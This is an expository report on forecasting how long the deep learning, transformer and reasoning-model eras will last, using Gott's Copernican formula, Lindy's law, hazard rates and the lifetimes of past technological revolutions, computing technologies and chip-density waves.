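# Forecasting how long the deep learning era will last from the lifetimes of past technologies

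## Three eras of modern AI and the argument from past lifetimes

Deep learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which many layers of simple computing units learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. It has led the field since 2012. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, are deep learning systems. Many technologies that once led their fields later lost their lead or stopped improving quickly. Some forecasters use how long those technologies lasted to estimate how long deep learning will keep improving.

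Forecasts of AI speeding up AI research often assume constant returns to research effort, meaning that the same effort keeps producing the same improvement. If deep learning's returns fell sharply, progress would be slower than those forecasts predict, unless a successor arrived in time to make up the loss.

### Neural networks, transformers and reasoning models

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, according to the news site Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. To train a network, researchers feed it examples, measure the error in its output and adjust the weights to reduce it. A deep network has several layers between input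 and output. Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes a vision system in which layers near the input respond to lines, curves and colours, and later layers combine these into windows, doors and street signs. Before deep learning, people had to supply such features by hand, for example by turning a medical scan into terms such as "inflammation" before a program could use it.

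The deep learning era is usually dated to September 2012, when AlexNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, won the ImageNet competition. The network was large for its time, ran on graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel), and beat the older methods by a wide margin.

The transformer is a neural network design that Vaswani and colleagues published in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation, attention, estimates how strongly each item in a sequence depends on every other item. Dhar gives the example of a chicken that did not cross the road because "it" was wet. Here "it" means the road, but if "wet" is changed to "tired", "it" means the chicken. Attention lets the network use the last word to work out what the pronoun refers to. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's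 length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples them.

Reasoning models are language models with a further stage of training. OpenAI (2024) released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The extra stage uses reinforcement learning. The model works through a problem in a long series of written steps, a grader scores the final answer, and that score is used to train every step. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that results improve both with more of this training and with more time on each problem after training. That gave developers two more ways to improve results with more computing power. In OpenAI's own tests, a reasoning model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

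### How old the eras are

The three eras nest inside one another. Today's reasoning models are transformers, and transformers are deep neural networks. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, compares this to an evolutionary tree, in which any two current chatbots share a recent common ancestor and a more distant one with everything else descended from early neural networks.

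Because these eras are nested, anything that replaced deep neural networks altogether would also replace transformers. The transformer is therefore at least as likely as deep learning to be displaced by any given date. But the end of the transformer era would not imply the end of deep learning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to replace large language models with a design called JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the next word or pixel. If he succeeded, the era of transformer-based language models might end while deep learning continued. Reasoning models fit this nesting less neatly because reinforcement learning is a training method, while the transformer is a design. If a new design replaced the transformer, developers could still train it to work through problems at length.

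The start dates are open to dispute, and the ages move with them.

| Starting event | Date | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation becomes widely known | 1986 | 40 years |
| Deep networks begin to beat older methods | 2010 | about 16 years |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 14 years |
| The transformer | June 2017 | about 9.5 years |
| Large-scale training of language models | 2019 or 2020 | about 6 or 7 years |
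| o1-preview | September 2024 | about 2.2 years |

Developers still train neural networks with backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it widely known in 1986, so deep learning is forty years old if it is defined by its training method. It is younger if its era began when neural networks came to dominate AI, which they had not done by 1986. A forecaster can defend either starting point but must use the same one for deep learning and for the technologies it is compared with, because a technology's invention and its rise to dominance can be decades apart.

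Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) make the case for 2010 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that the features people associate with AlexNet had all appeared earlier. Researchers were training image-recognition networks on GPUs by 2006. By 2010, some networks had as many as nine hidden layers, compared with eight in AlexNet, and deep networks were already setting records on handwritten digits. Sevilla and colleagues also estimated the computing power used to train more than 100 milestone systems. It doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. These growth rates barely change if the break is placed in 2012 instead, so the acceleration is a solid finding, but the start date remains unsettled.

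They found a possible further break in late 2015, when AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go, began a line of company-funded systems that needed 10 to 100 times more computing power than their contemporaries, though they say they are not confident in this distinction. The turn to large-scale training of language models is usually dated later, to 2019, with OpenAI's GPT-2, or to 2020, with GPT-3 and the first well-known scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. The reasoning-model era also had precursors. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as trained for chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate steps, but users were already prompting ordinary models to write such steps in 2022.

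Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and later co-founded OpenAI, divides the same years differently. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried out many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe that reliably gave better results with more data and computing power. He thinks the field is now back in an age of research, with much bigger computers, because the supply of training text is finite and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

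Sutskever has a stake in this reading because he runs a company whose strategy depends on new research, and the Transformer article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. He also attached error bars to his dates. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary posted the same day, gives them as a few years either way, which is a large margin for a five-year period. His division is still useful because all of its periods fall within the deep learning era. They differ in how researchers obtain their gains, and in the same interview he expressed strong confidence in deep learning itself.

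Dhar's division of AI history raises a harder problem for counting lifetimes. He lists four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence", by which he means large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. On that count, general intelligence has already succeeded deep learning, though Dhar notes that it is also built from deep neural networks. People who agree on every event since 2012 can therefore still disagree about whether the deep learning paradigm has ended.

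### Paradigms, S-curves and hazard rates

The economist Giovanni Dosi brought the word "paradigm" from the history of science into the study of technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Dosi and Nelson later described a technological paradigm, in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (2009), as combining a body of practice, a body of understanding that professionals in the field largely share, and often a notion of what the finished product should look like. Engineers use the paradigm to judge which problems are worth attacking and which kinds of solution are promising. In this report, "paradigm" likewise means a shared technical approach within which a field makes most of its improvements.

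Because everyone works on similar problems with similar methods, progress tends to run in a steady direction, which Dosi calls a trajectory. Aircraft designers improved the trade-offs between power, weight, speed and range along fairly regular lines for decades, and chip makers did the same with density, speed and cost. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) claims that these regularities hold under different market conditions, and that when they break, the break tends to coincide with a radical change in the underlying knowledge. If that is right, a steady trend helps predict progress while the paradigm lasts but is little help in predicting what follows it.

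Dosi and Nelson reserve the term "paradigm" for narrow technologies such as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine, and distinguish these from economy-wide constellations such as electricity or information technology. Deep learning could plausibly belong to either group, and a forecaster who compares it with electricity will expect a different lifetime from one who compares it with the internal combustion engine.

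Many accounts of technology describe progress within a paradigm as an S-curve: a slow start, rapid growth and a levelling off. The simplest mathematical version is the logistic curve. If K is the ceiling and y the performance reached so far, the proportional growth rate is

r × (1 − y/K)

where r is the rate at the very beginning. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90% of its first rate. At half the ceiling it has dropped to 50%, and at nine tenths to 10%. Early data therefore look almost exactly like unlimited exponential growth, and small errors of measurement are enough to hide the ceiling. A forecaster who knows that deep learning follows an S-curve still does not know where on the curve it stands.

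The curve also mixes up time and effort. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train a typical milestone system grew more than fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022, compared with roughly 1.5-fold a year before 2010. When inputs rise that fast, performance can keep improving for years after current returns (the capability gained for a given increase in computing power, data and research effort) have begun to fall.

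The hazard rate is the chance that something which has survived so far will end in the next year. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, a paradigm has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of lasting another decade. At 10% a year, the chance is about 35%. If the hazard is constant, a paradigm's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. The hazard rises with age if paradigms wear out as they approach a ceiling, and falls with age if those that have lasted long tend to be the robust ones. Lindy's law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it should be expected to last, depends on a falling hazard.

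### Two ways for an era to end

An era can end by displacement, when a successor takes over, or by stall, when the rate of improvement falls and stays low. Speech recognition went through a displacement. Sevilla and colleagues trace it from a 2009 workshop, whose organisers argued that the field would need deep networks, to a 2012 paper presenting four leading laboratories' shared view that such networks would bring major advances. Deep networks displaced the older methods because they were better, which could happen even while the older methods were still improving.

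Expert systems are an example of a stall. These programs applied if-then rules that engineers had gathered from human specialists, such as doctors diagnosing infections. According to Dhar, extracting the rules could take years or even decades, and rules that made sense individually produced unexpected results when many were combined. Adding more rules brought diminishing returns. Machine learning eventually took over, but on his account these difficulties came first and helped push researchers towards it.

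AI progress could speed up if a better method displaces deep learning, but it would slow down if deep learning stalls with no successor. A forecast such as "deep learning has about a decade left" is compatible with both outcomes.

### The argument step by step

Stated as premises, the argument from past lifetimes runs as follows.

1. Past technological paradigms had typical lifetimes, which vary but form a pattern.
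2. Deep learning belongs with those paradigms, so their record is a fair guide to it.
3. Deep learning has reached a certain age, about 14 years if the count starts with AlexNet.
4. Therefore the chance that it ends within the next x years equals the share of past paradigms that ended within x years of reaching that age, among those that reached it at all.

The forecast should count only past paradigms that lasted at least as long as deep learning already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster has records of 20 past paradigms, that 8 ended before their fourteenth year and that 3 more ended in the ten years after it. Of the 12 that survived the early years, 3 ended in the next ten, which gives deep learning a 25% chance of ending by year 24. Counting all 20 would raise the estimate to 55%, because it would include the 8 short-lived paradigms that deep learning has already outlived.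 Someone who dates the start of the era to 1986 has to exclude every paradigm that lasted less than forty years, and may have only two or three cases left to count.

Premise 1 needs records that all use the same definition of an ending, because an average of stalls and displacements describes neither. The records can come from other industries or from AI itself, where one rule of thumb is that each technique lasts about a decade. Alexander's version of the argument concerns only displacement. He asks when the next advance as important as the transformer will appear, and estimates about nine more years because the transformer is nine years old. His figure is not an estimate of when returns to transformers will fall, which he thinks has not happened yet.

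The argument depends most on premise 2, which sets the reference class, the past cases from which the forecast is drawn. Dosi and Nelson argue that extrapolating a technology's trajectory makes the future seem less uncertain to engineers and firms but does not turn that uncertainty into known odds, and they point to persistent errors in forecasts of what innovation will cost and earn. Counting lifetimes avoids part of this objection, because a frequency among past cases does not require anyone to foresee how a technology will develop. But deep learning must still resemble those cases in whatever made them last or fail, and its age alone cannot establish that.

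## Estimating remaining life from age alone

A forecaster with no records of past technologies can still estimate deep learning's remaining life from its age. The method dates from 1969, when J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall. Gott recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations, only the fact that the Wall was eight years old. He told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He published the reasoning in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

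### From a random moment to a probability

Gott applies the Copernican principle to time. This is the idea that an observer's position is unlikely to be special, because ordinary positions far outnumber special ones. For example, he had not gone to Berlin to see the Wall go up or come down, so his visit was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's lifetime.

Let a be the age of something and T its unknown total lifetime. If the present is a random point in that lifetime, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

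1. The thing lasts more than y further years if T is greater than a + y.
2. This is the same as a/T being less than a/(a + y).
3. A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a 30% chance of falling below 0.3, and likewise a chance of a/(a + y) of falling below a/(a + y).

The chance of lasting more than y further years is therefore

a/(a + y)

The median remaining life equals the present age, a, because the chance of surviving another y years is one half when y = a. This is Lindy's law in its simplest form. The chance of survival is 75% at y = a/3 and 25% at y = 3a. For the eight-year-old Berlin Wall, these points are two and two-thirds years and 24 years, the limits Gott gave. A 95% interval for remaining life runs from a/39 to 39a.

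Gott tested the 95% interval on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper appeared. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the interval. Gott also tested it on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that it held for 295, failed for 17 and was undecided for one.

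These results are weaker evidence than they look. The top of the interval is about 1,500 times the bottom, so most forecasts will succeed. Gott also calculated that the interval would hold for 96% of the people alive in 1993, even though people age and an 80-year-old does not have an even chance of reaching 160. A high success rate suggests the test date was not special, but it is no reason to think that older things have longer futures.

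A stricter test has the opposite problem, because any technology would fail it for most of its lifetime. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* applies this test to the wheeled changing huts that bathers used from about 1735 to the early 1920s. Doubling the huts' age would have predicted their total lifetime to within 25% only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of their history. Doubling is that accurate only from 37.5% to 62.5% of the way through any technology's lifetime, so neither test can show whether technologies follow Lindy's law.

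### What the rule gives for the three eras

In 1993, when Britain's Conservative Party had governed for 14 years, three mathematicians used Gott's formula to predict with 95% confidence that it would stay in power for between 4.3 months and 546 more years. It lost power 3.6 years later. Deep learning, counted from AlexNet, is now also 14 years old, so the formula gives it the same 95% interval. That interval is too wide to be useful, and the quartiles are more informative.

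| Era | Age in December 2026 | 25% chance of ending within | 50% chance of ending within | 75% chance of ending within | Chance of ending within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 14 years | 4.7 years | 14 years | 42 years | 22% |
| Transformer | 9.5 years | 3.2 years | 9.5 years | 28.5 years | 30% |
| Reasoning model | 2.25 years | 9 months | 2.25 years | 6.75 years | 64% |

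These figures count both displacement by a newer technology and stalled progress as the end of an era, so the 64% chance that the reasoning-model era ends by late 2030 is not the chance that progress slows.

The more a different start date changes deep learning's age, the more it changes the estimate. Dating the era from 2010 instead of 2012 lowers the chance that it ends within four years only from 22% to 20%, but dating it from backpropagation in 1986 lowers the chance to 9%. Counting from the start of large-scale language-model training, in 2019 or 2020, raises it to 36% or 40%.

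The rule also has difficulty with overlapping eras. *Against the Copernicans* (Weatherson, 2007) gives the example of two plays that are still running, A and B, where A opened first. They have been running together for exactly as long as B has run, so the rule gives the same chance that both will still be running at a future date as that B will. That can only be right if A is certain to be running whenever B is, which is absurd for ordinary plays.

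The absurd conclusion happens to be true for transformers and deep learning, because the transformer era is part of the deep learning era. It fails for reasoning models and transformers, because reasoning training could outlive the transformer. One reader of Weatherson's post objected that a visitor who finds both plays running has not seen A at a random point in its run, because the visitor could not have arrived before B opened. Another replied that almost no observation would then be random, because something newer is nearly always under way. A forecaster can use each row of the table on its own, but cannot combine the rows to get the chance that two eras both survive.

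### Why survival can count as evidence

Under Gott's formula, the hazard rate is roughly one divided by the age. This gives deep learning about a 7% chance of ending in the next year, falling to about half that if it lasts to age 28. Ord's explanation for this decline does not require the thing to become stronger.

He begins with a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. An urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If every proportion was equally likely before the first draw and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2), and the median length of the remaining white run is n. The urn's contents never change, so the median grows with n only because a longer white run is stronger evidence that black balls are rare.

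The same reasoning works in continuous time. Suppose a paradigm has a constant hazard h, and the forecaster considers every value of h between 0 and some maximum K equally likely. Averaging over those values, the chance of surviving to time t is

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

Once Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), which halves whenever t doubles, as Gott's formula requires. A technology would have had under a 2% chance of surviving fourteen years at a hazard of 30% a year, and about a 50% chance at 5% a year. Deep learning's survival so far therefore favours the lower hazard, even if deep learning has not become more durable.

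Ord then lets the hazard rise. If it grows as a power of age and the forecaster is unsure only of its scale, the long-run formula becomes

(a/(a + y))^k

where k is one more than the power. The median remaining life is then a × (2^(1/k) − 1). For a hazard that rises in direct proportion to age, k is 2 and the median is 0.41a. A longer past still implies a longer future, although the thing is becoming more likely to fail every year, because the forecaster keeps learning that it is one of the sturdier examples.

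The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life. It also fades if the forecaster is certain that the hazard exceeds some fixed level above zero, because long survival then cannot lower the estimated hazard below that level.

With k = 2, deep learning's median remaining life drops from 14 years to 5.8, and its chance of ending within four years rises from 22% to 40%. The four-year chance becomes 50% for transformers and 87% for reasoning models. Ord also describes a mechanism, due to Nassim Taleb, that lengthens the forecast. If a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random and the thing ends when it reaches some minimum, k is one half. Deep learning's median remaining life is then 42 years and its four-year chance is 12%. Age alone does not determine k, so the 22% estimate lies within a range from 12% to 40%.

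### Alexander's two estimates

Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in two May 2026 posts. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, he replies to people who expect AI progress to level off soon because every exponential trend eventually does. He notes that forecasters have often announced a levelling off too early, and proposes Lindy's law as the default for anyone who treats AI as a complete mystery. He dates the scaling era from 2019 and expects the trend to continue for another seven years "on average", with a 22% chance that it lasts less than two more years.

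The 22% chance of less than two more years is correct, since 2/(7 + 2) is 22%. But seven years is the median remaining life under that formula, not the average, which is infinite because of the small chance of very long lifetimes. Ord shows that the average remaining life equals the age only if k = 2, which would raise the chance of less than two more years from 22% to 40%. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible starting point, which would lower the 22% to 18%.

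In his other post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he estimates a 25% chance of a new advance as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within five. The lower quartile of remaining life is a third of the current age, so the nine-year-old transformer gives three years, and deep learning, which he counts from 2010, gives five and a third. Counting from AlexNet gives 4.7 years, which also rounds to five.

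The two posts use the same law for opposite purposes. It applies to any interval with a known beginning and an unknown end, whether that end is a trend stopping or a new breakthrough arriving. The shorter the history, the sooner the law predicts both the end of the current trend and the arrival of a successor. It does not determine which will happen first. If the two events were independent, a seven-year-old trend would have about a 54% chance of stopping before a successor to a nine-year-old transformer arrived. They are probably not independent, because falling returns would give companies a reason to look harder for alternatives, and Alexander expects a successor to take over where the old paradigm stops.

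He also thinks successors will arrive sooner than the law implies, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI systems may soon do research too. He therefore treats the law's estimate as an upper bound. The adjustment is reasonable, but it uses information beyond age. A forecaster who uses such information to judge when successors will arrive should also use what is known about the costs and limits of the present trend.

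### The dispute over Gott's derivation

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects how Gott derived his formula. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he imagines a timer set for 30 minutes that has been running for 20. Gott's formula gives a two-in-three chance that the timer will run for at least ten more minutes, but exactly ten remain.

In a later paper, Caves (2008) argues that this reasoning fails once the observer knows a process's age. Among a large collection of processes that began at random times and are still under way, half are in the first half of their lives, whatever their lifetimes are. But once an observer learns that a particular process is 14 years old, only processes of that age are relevant, and the share of them that reach 28 depends on how lifetimes are distributed. The observer should discard every lifetime shorter than 14 years and keep the relative odds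 of the rest unchanged.

Gott's and Caves's calculations differ by a factor of T, the total lifetime. In a version of the argument from his 2007 paper, Gott starts with equal odds for every order of magnitude, so a lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100. This makes the probability density of lifetimes proportional to 1/T. The longer a process lasts, the less likely an observer is to catch it at exactly age a, which contributes another factor of 1/T. The product is 1/T², which yields Gott's formula. Caves points out that long-lived processes are also more likely to be under way when someone looks, which multiplies the result by T. This cancels one of Gott's two factors, so learning the age only rules out lifetimes shorter than a.

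The philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006) reply in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's starting odds may already describe the processes under way today, in which case the extra factor counts the same thing twice. They defend a weaker claim, which could hold even if Gott's exact numbers are wrong. Someone who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years should expect the second to keep erupting longer.

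Members of Caves's department owned 24 dogs, six of them over ten years old. For each of the six, Caves also offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by mid-2008 Caves had confirmed that all six were dead. Gott answered that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition and that the formula works for a dog chosen at random. But people don't choose deep learning at random either; they ask about it because it leads its field.

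Caves accepts Gott's formula as the best available guide when a forecaster cannot identify a relevant time scale. Gott says he uses it because he does not know the scale, not because he thinks there is none. Both therefore accept that better information about lifetimes should replace the formula, but they disagree about how much a forecaster can infer from age before that information is available.

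### A question asked during a boom

Gott would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Monton and Kierland give the example of a tour bus that takes visitors to watch a geyser start. The visitors would see a young geyser however long geysers last, so they can't use its age to estimate how long it will last. A similar objection applies to forecasts of deep learning's lifetime, since people make them while the technology is booming and companies are spending heavily on it.

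Monton and Kierland reply that a moment can be special without being special in time. Suppose each geyser shoots purple liquid once, at an unknown stage of its eruption, and a ranger brings visitors to see it. The visitors come because of the purple liquid, but seeing it doesn't tell them how far through the eruption they are, so the eruption's age is still informative. The objection therefore matters only if booms tend to come early or late in a paradigm's life. If people asked how much longer a paradigm will last only during its first half, a typical asker would be a quarter of the way through, and deep learning's median remaining life would be 42 years. If they asked only during the second half, it would be 4.7 years. The logistic curve doesn't help much in choosing between these, since absolute gains on it are largest at the midpoint.

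The start date is a related problem, because observers recognise a technological era only after it has had some success, whereas a play has a known opening night. Few people in late 2012 could have asked how long the deep learning era would last, because they did not know it had begun. The random-moment argument applies only to the period in which someone could have asked the question. If people could recognise the era only from 2016, the relevant age would be ten years. The median remaining life would also drop to ten years, and the chance of an end within four years would rise to 29%. This correction has a smaller effect than changing k.

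### Hazards that fall and hazards that rise

Hazard falls with age when the weakest members of a group fail first, or when survival makes a thing harder to replace. Both could apply to technologies. In 2007, when the World Wide Web was about 15 years old, Gott's formula gave it a less than even chance of surviving until 2025. Weatherson offered to bet that it would survive, and he would have won. One of his readers pointed out that a communication protocol with millions of users is much harder to kill than one with a handful. Deep learning has also gained trained engineers, specialised chips and software, which a rival would have to match or reuse.

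Hazard rises when a technology uses up its easier improvements or the inputs it depends on. In Ord's analysis, moderate wear of this kind shortens the forecast, but a technology with a longer past is still expected to last longer. Exponential wear removes that advantage. If the yearly risk of a stall rose in proportion to training compute, which has grown exponentially, deep learning's age would give no reason to expect a stall to be far off. Its age could still give some reason to expect that rivals won't displace it soon, because the skills and equipment that protect it from them do not depend on how fast it is improving.

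Known physical limits can override the age rule. Astral Codex Ten uses the airspeed record as an example, since an engineer who knew that ramjets top out at around 3,500 km/h would not have needed Lindy's law. A limit can also be combined with the rule. Suppose a forecaster were sure that deep learning's returns could not hold up for more than 30 years in total, a figure invented for illustration. Ruling out longer lifetimes reduces the median remaining life from 14 years to about five, and raises the chance of an end within four years from 22% to 42%.

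Gott gives an example of how much such information can narrow a forecast. When his 1993 paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days, which alone gave a 95% interval of 3 to 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents who had served at least as long, Gott narrowed the interval to 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the two-term limit and the chances of re-election, resignation and death narrowed it again, to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton served 2,795 more days. For deep learning, the closest equivalent to the list of earlier presidents is the record of how long other technologies lasted.

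## How long paradigms lasted in other industries

How long a past technology lasted depends on how broadly it is defined. Information technology as a whole has been spreading since the early 1970s. The integrated circuit, one of its components, dates from about 1958, and each wave of improvement in integrated circuits has lasted about nine years.

### Revolutions, computing technologies and waves of chip improvement

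The economist Carlota Perez divides the industrial era into five technological revolutions, each a group of related technologies that spreads through the whole economy. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) dates each revolution from the first niche uses of its new technologies to economic maturity, when growth has begun to stagnate and the next revolution's technologies are already visible.

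On these dates, the four completed revolutions lasted between 33 and 63 years. The shortest, the age of steel, electricity and heavy engineering, overlapped with its successor by more than a decade, so 33 years understates how long its technologies kept spreading. Each revolution went through a financial bubble and then a recession, and the recession began 15 to 29 years after the revolution started. In the four completed revolutions, the most prosperous years came after that recession, so a crash in investment does not end a paradigm under this rule.

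Other scholars divide the same history differently. Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum counts two completed revolutions of 86 and 99 years, while Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee count a single machine age from the late 1700s to 2000. Perez and Murray Leach argue that nobody can judge such schemes right or wrong, because each is a theoretical framework for answering a different question.

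In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure grew exponentially through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, telephone relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still keep the vacuum.

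These technologies are hard to date consistently. In remarks printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil dates the first three by well-known machines: the punch-card equipment of the 1890 American census, the relay computers that British codebreakers used in 1942, and the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *A Brief History of Computing, starting in 150 BC* lists a relay computer from one year earlier, Konrad Zuse's Z3, but the difference hardly changes the intervals.

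Kurzweil gives approximate dates for the transistor (1947) and the integrated circuit (1958), rather than for the computers built with them. Mixing these component dates with machine dates would make the transistor older than the vacuum-tube machine it replaced. His example of transistor computers is the machines used in the first space launches, which began in 1957. If we date each paradigm by its machines, vacuum tubes led for about five years.

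Kurzweil also claimed that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. Computing has not followed that pattern since. Integrated circuits are now about 68 years old, as long as the period from the 1890 census machines to the first integrated circuit.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for shorter waves within the integrated-circuit era. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years, but part of that growth came from making chips larger. Burg and Ausubel therefore measured transistors per square millimetre, using the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. They fitted a sum of logistic curves, in which wave i contributes

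K_i / (1 + e^(−r_i(t − τ_i)))

where K_i is the level at which the wave saturates, r_i is its growth rate and τ_i is its midpoint. A wave takes ln(81)/r_i years to go from 10% to 90% of its growth.

The best fit had six waves of growth in transistor density. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely grew for at least three. The waves lasted 7 to 11 years and averaged nine. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to new techniques, such as the silicon gates that Intel introduced around 1970.

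The pauses partly result from the method, because the algorithm that supplied starting values for the fit searched for growth spurts followed by several flat years. A model with only two waves, centred on 1979 and 2008, also fitted better than steady exponential growth. A statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured six waves over two, but the choice greatly affects lifetimes, because the midpoints are about nine years apart with six waves and about thirty with two.

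Burg and Ausubel publish a midpoint for each wave but no start date, so the chip lifetimes below run from one midpoint to the next. Unfinished lifetimes run to 2026, except for the last chip wave's, which runs to 2013, when its data end.

| Paradigm | Dates | Years | Rule for start and end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771–1829 | 58 | First niche uses to next revolution | Perez and Murray Leach |
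| Steam and railways | 1829–1875 | 46 | First niche uses to next revolution | Perez and Murray Leach |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875–1908 | 33 | First niche uses to next revolution | Perez and Murray Leach |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908–1971 | 63 | First niche uses to next revolution | Perez and Murray Leach |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971– | 55 so far | First niche uses to the present | Perez and Murray Leach |
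| Electromechanical machines | 1890–1942 | 52 | Well-known machine to next technology's machine | *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* |
| Relays | 1942–1952 | 10 | Well-known machine to next technology's machine | *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* |
| Vacuum tubes | 1952–1957 | 5 | Well-known machine to first space launches | Kurzweil |
| Transistors | c. 1947–1958 | 11 | Component to next component | Kurzweil |
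| Integrated circuits | c. 1958– | 68 so far | Component to the present | Kurzweil |
| Chip wave A | 1966–1972 | 6 | Midpoint to next midpoint | Burg and Ausubel |
| Chip wave B | 1972–1980 | 8 | Midpoint to next midpoint | Burg and Ausubel |
| Chip wave C | 1980–1991 | 11 | Midpoint to next midpoint | Burg and Ausubel |
| Chip wave D | 1991–1999 | 8 | Midpoint to next midpoint | Burg and Ausubel |
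| Chip wave E | 1999–2008 | 9 | Midpoint to next midpoint | Burg and Ausubel |
| Chip wave F | 2008– | at least 5 | Midpoint to end of data | Burg and Ausubel |

### How many ended within four more years

For each AI era, the next table counts the paradigms that lasted longer than the era has so far, and how many of those ended within four more years. The count for reasoning models leaves out chip wave F because its data stop before the four-year window closes. For comparison, the last column gives the chance of ending within four more years under Gott's formula.

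| Age in December 2026 | Revolutions | Computing technologies | Chip waves | All | Gott's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 years (reasoning models) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 15 (13%) | 64% |
| 9.5 years (transformers) | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 30% |
| 14 years (deep learning) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | none left | 0 of 7 (0%) | 22% |

The match at 9.5 years is a coincidence. If we also date transistors by well-known machines, transistors led for only about a year before the integrated circuit appeared, and the share drops to 2 of 9, or 22%. Burg and Ausubel's midpoints are uncertain by about a year either way. If wave E lasted ten years instead of nine, the share rises to 4 of 11, or 36%.

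The seven paradigms that survived to 14 years are too few to contradict Gott's formula. If each had a 22% chance of ending in the next four years, as the formula predicts, all seven would still have survived about 17% of the time.

The pooled shares also depend heavily on how many cases come from each level. The shortest revolution lasted 33 years, so none ended in any of the three windows, and no completed chip wave lasted more than 11 years. Adding ten more chip waves would raise the share at 2.25 years but leave the share at 14 years unchanged. The shares are therefore of little use until a forecaster decides which level deep learning belongs to.

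The three levels also differ in how their eras end. A chip wave ends when growth stalls, and a new technique then restarts growth. Kurzweil's technologies end when a newer technology displaces them, usually after they have little room left to improve. Perez's revolutions end when stagnation coincides with a visible successor. The 30% share therefore mixes stalls with displacements.

The start dates are also mismatched, because Perez's rule counts from early niche uses, while AlexNet marks when deep learning began to dominate. The 1986 start date is closer to her rule and makes deep learning 40 years old. Six of the paradigms lasted longer than 40 years, and none of them ended within the next four. Gott's formula gives a 40-year-old paradigm a 9% chance of ending within four years.

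### Forgotten technologies and unfinished lifetimes

All of these lists leave out technologies that failed early. Kurzweil chose famous machines, and the sources for his later chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, are mostly online chronologies of computing. These chronologies are unlikely to include an approach that led for three years and then disappeared. Perez's revolutions are even more selective, since a group of technologies counts only if it transforms the economy.

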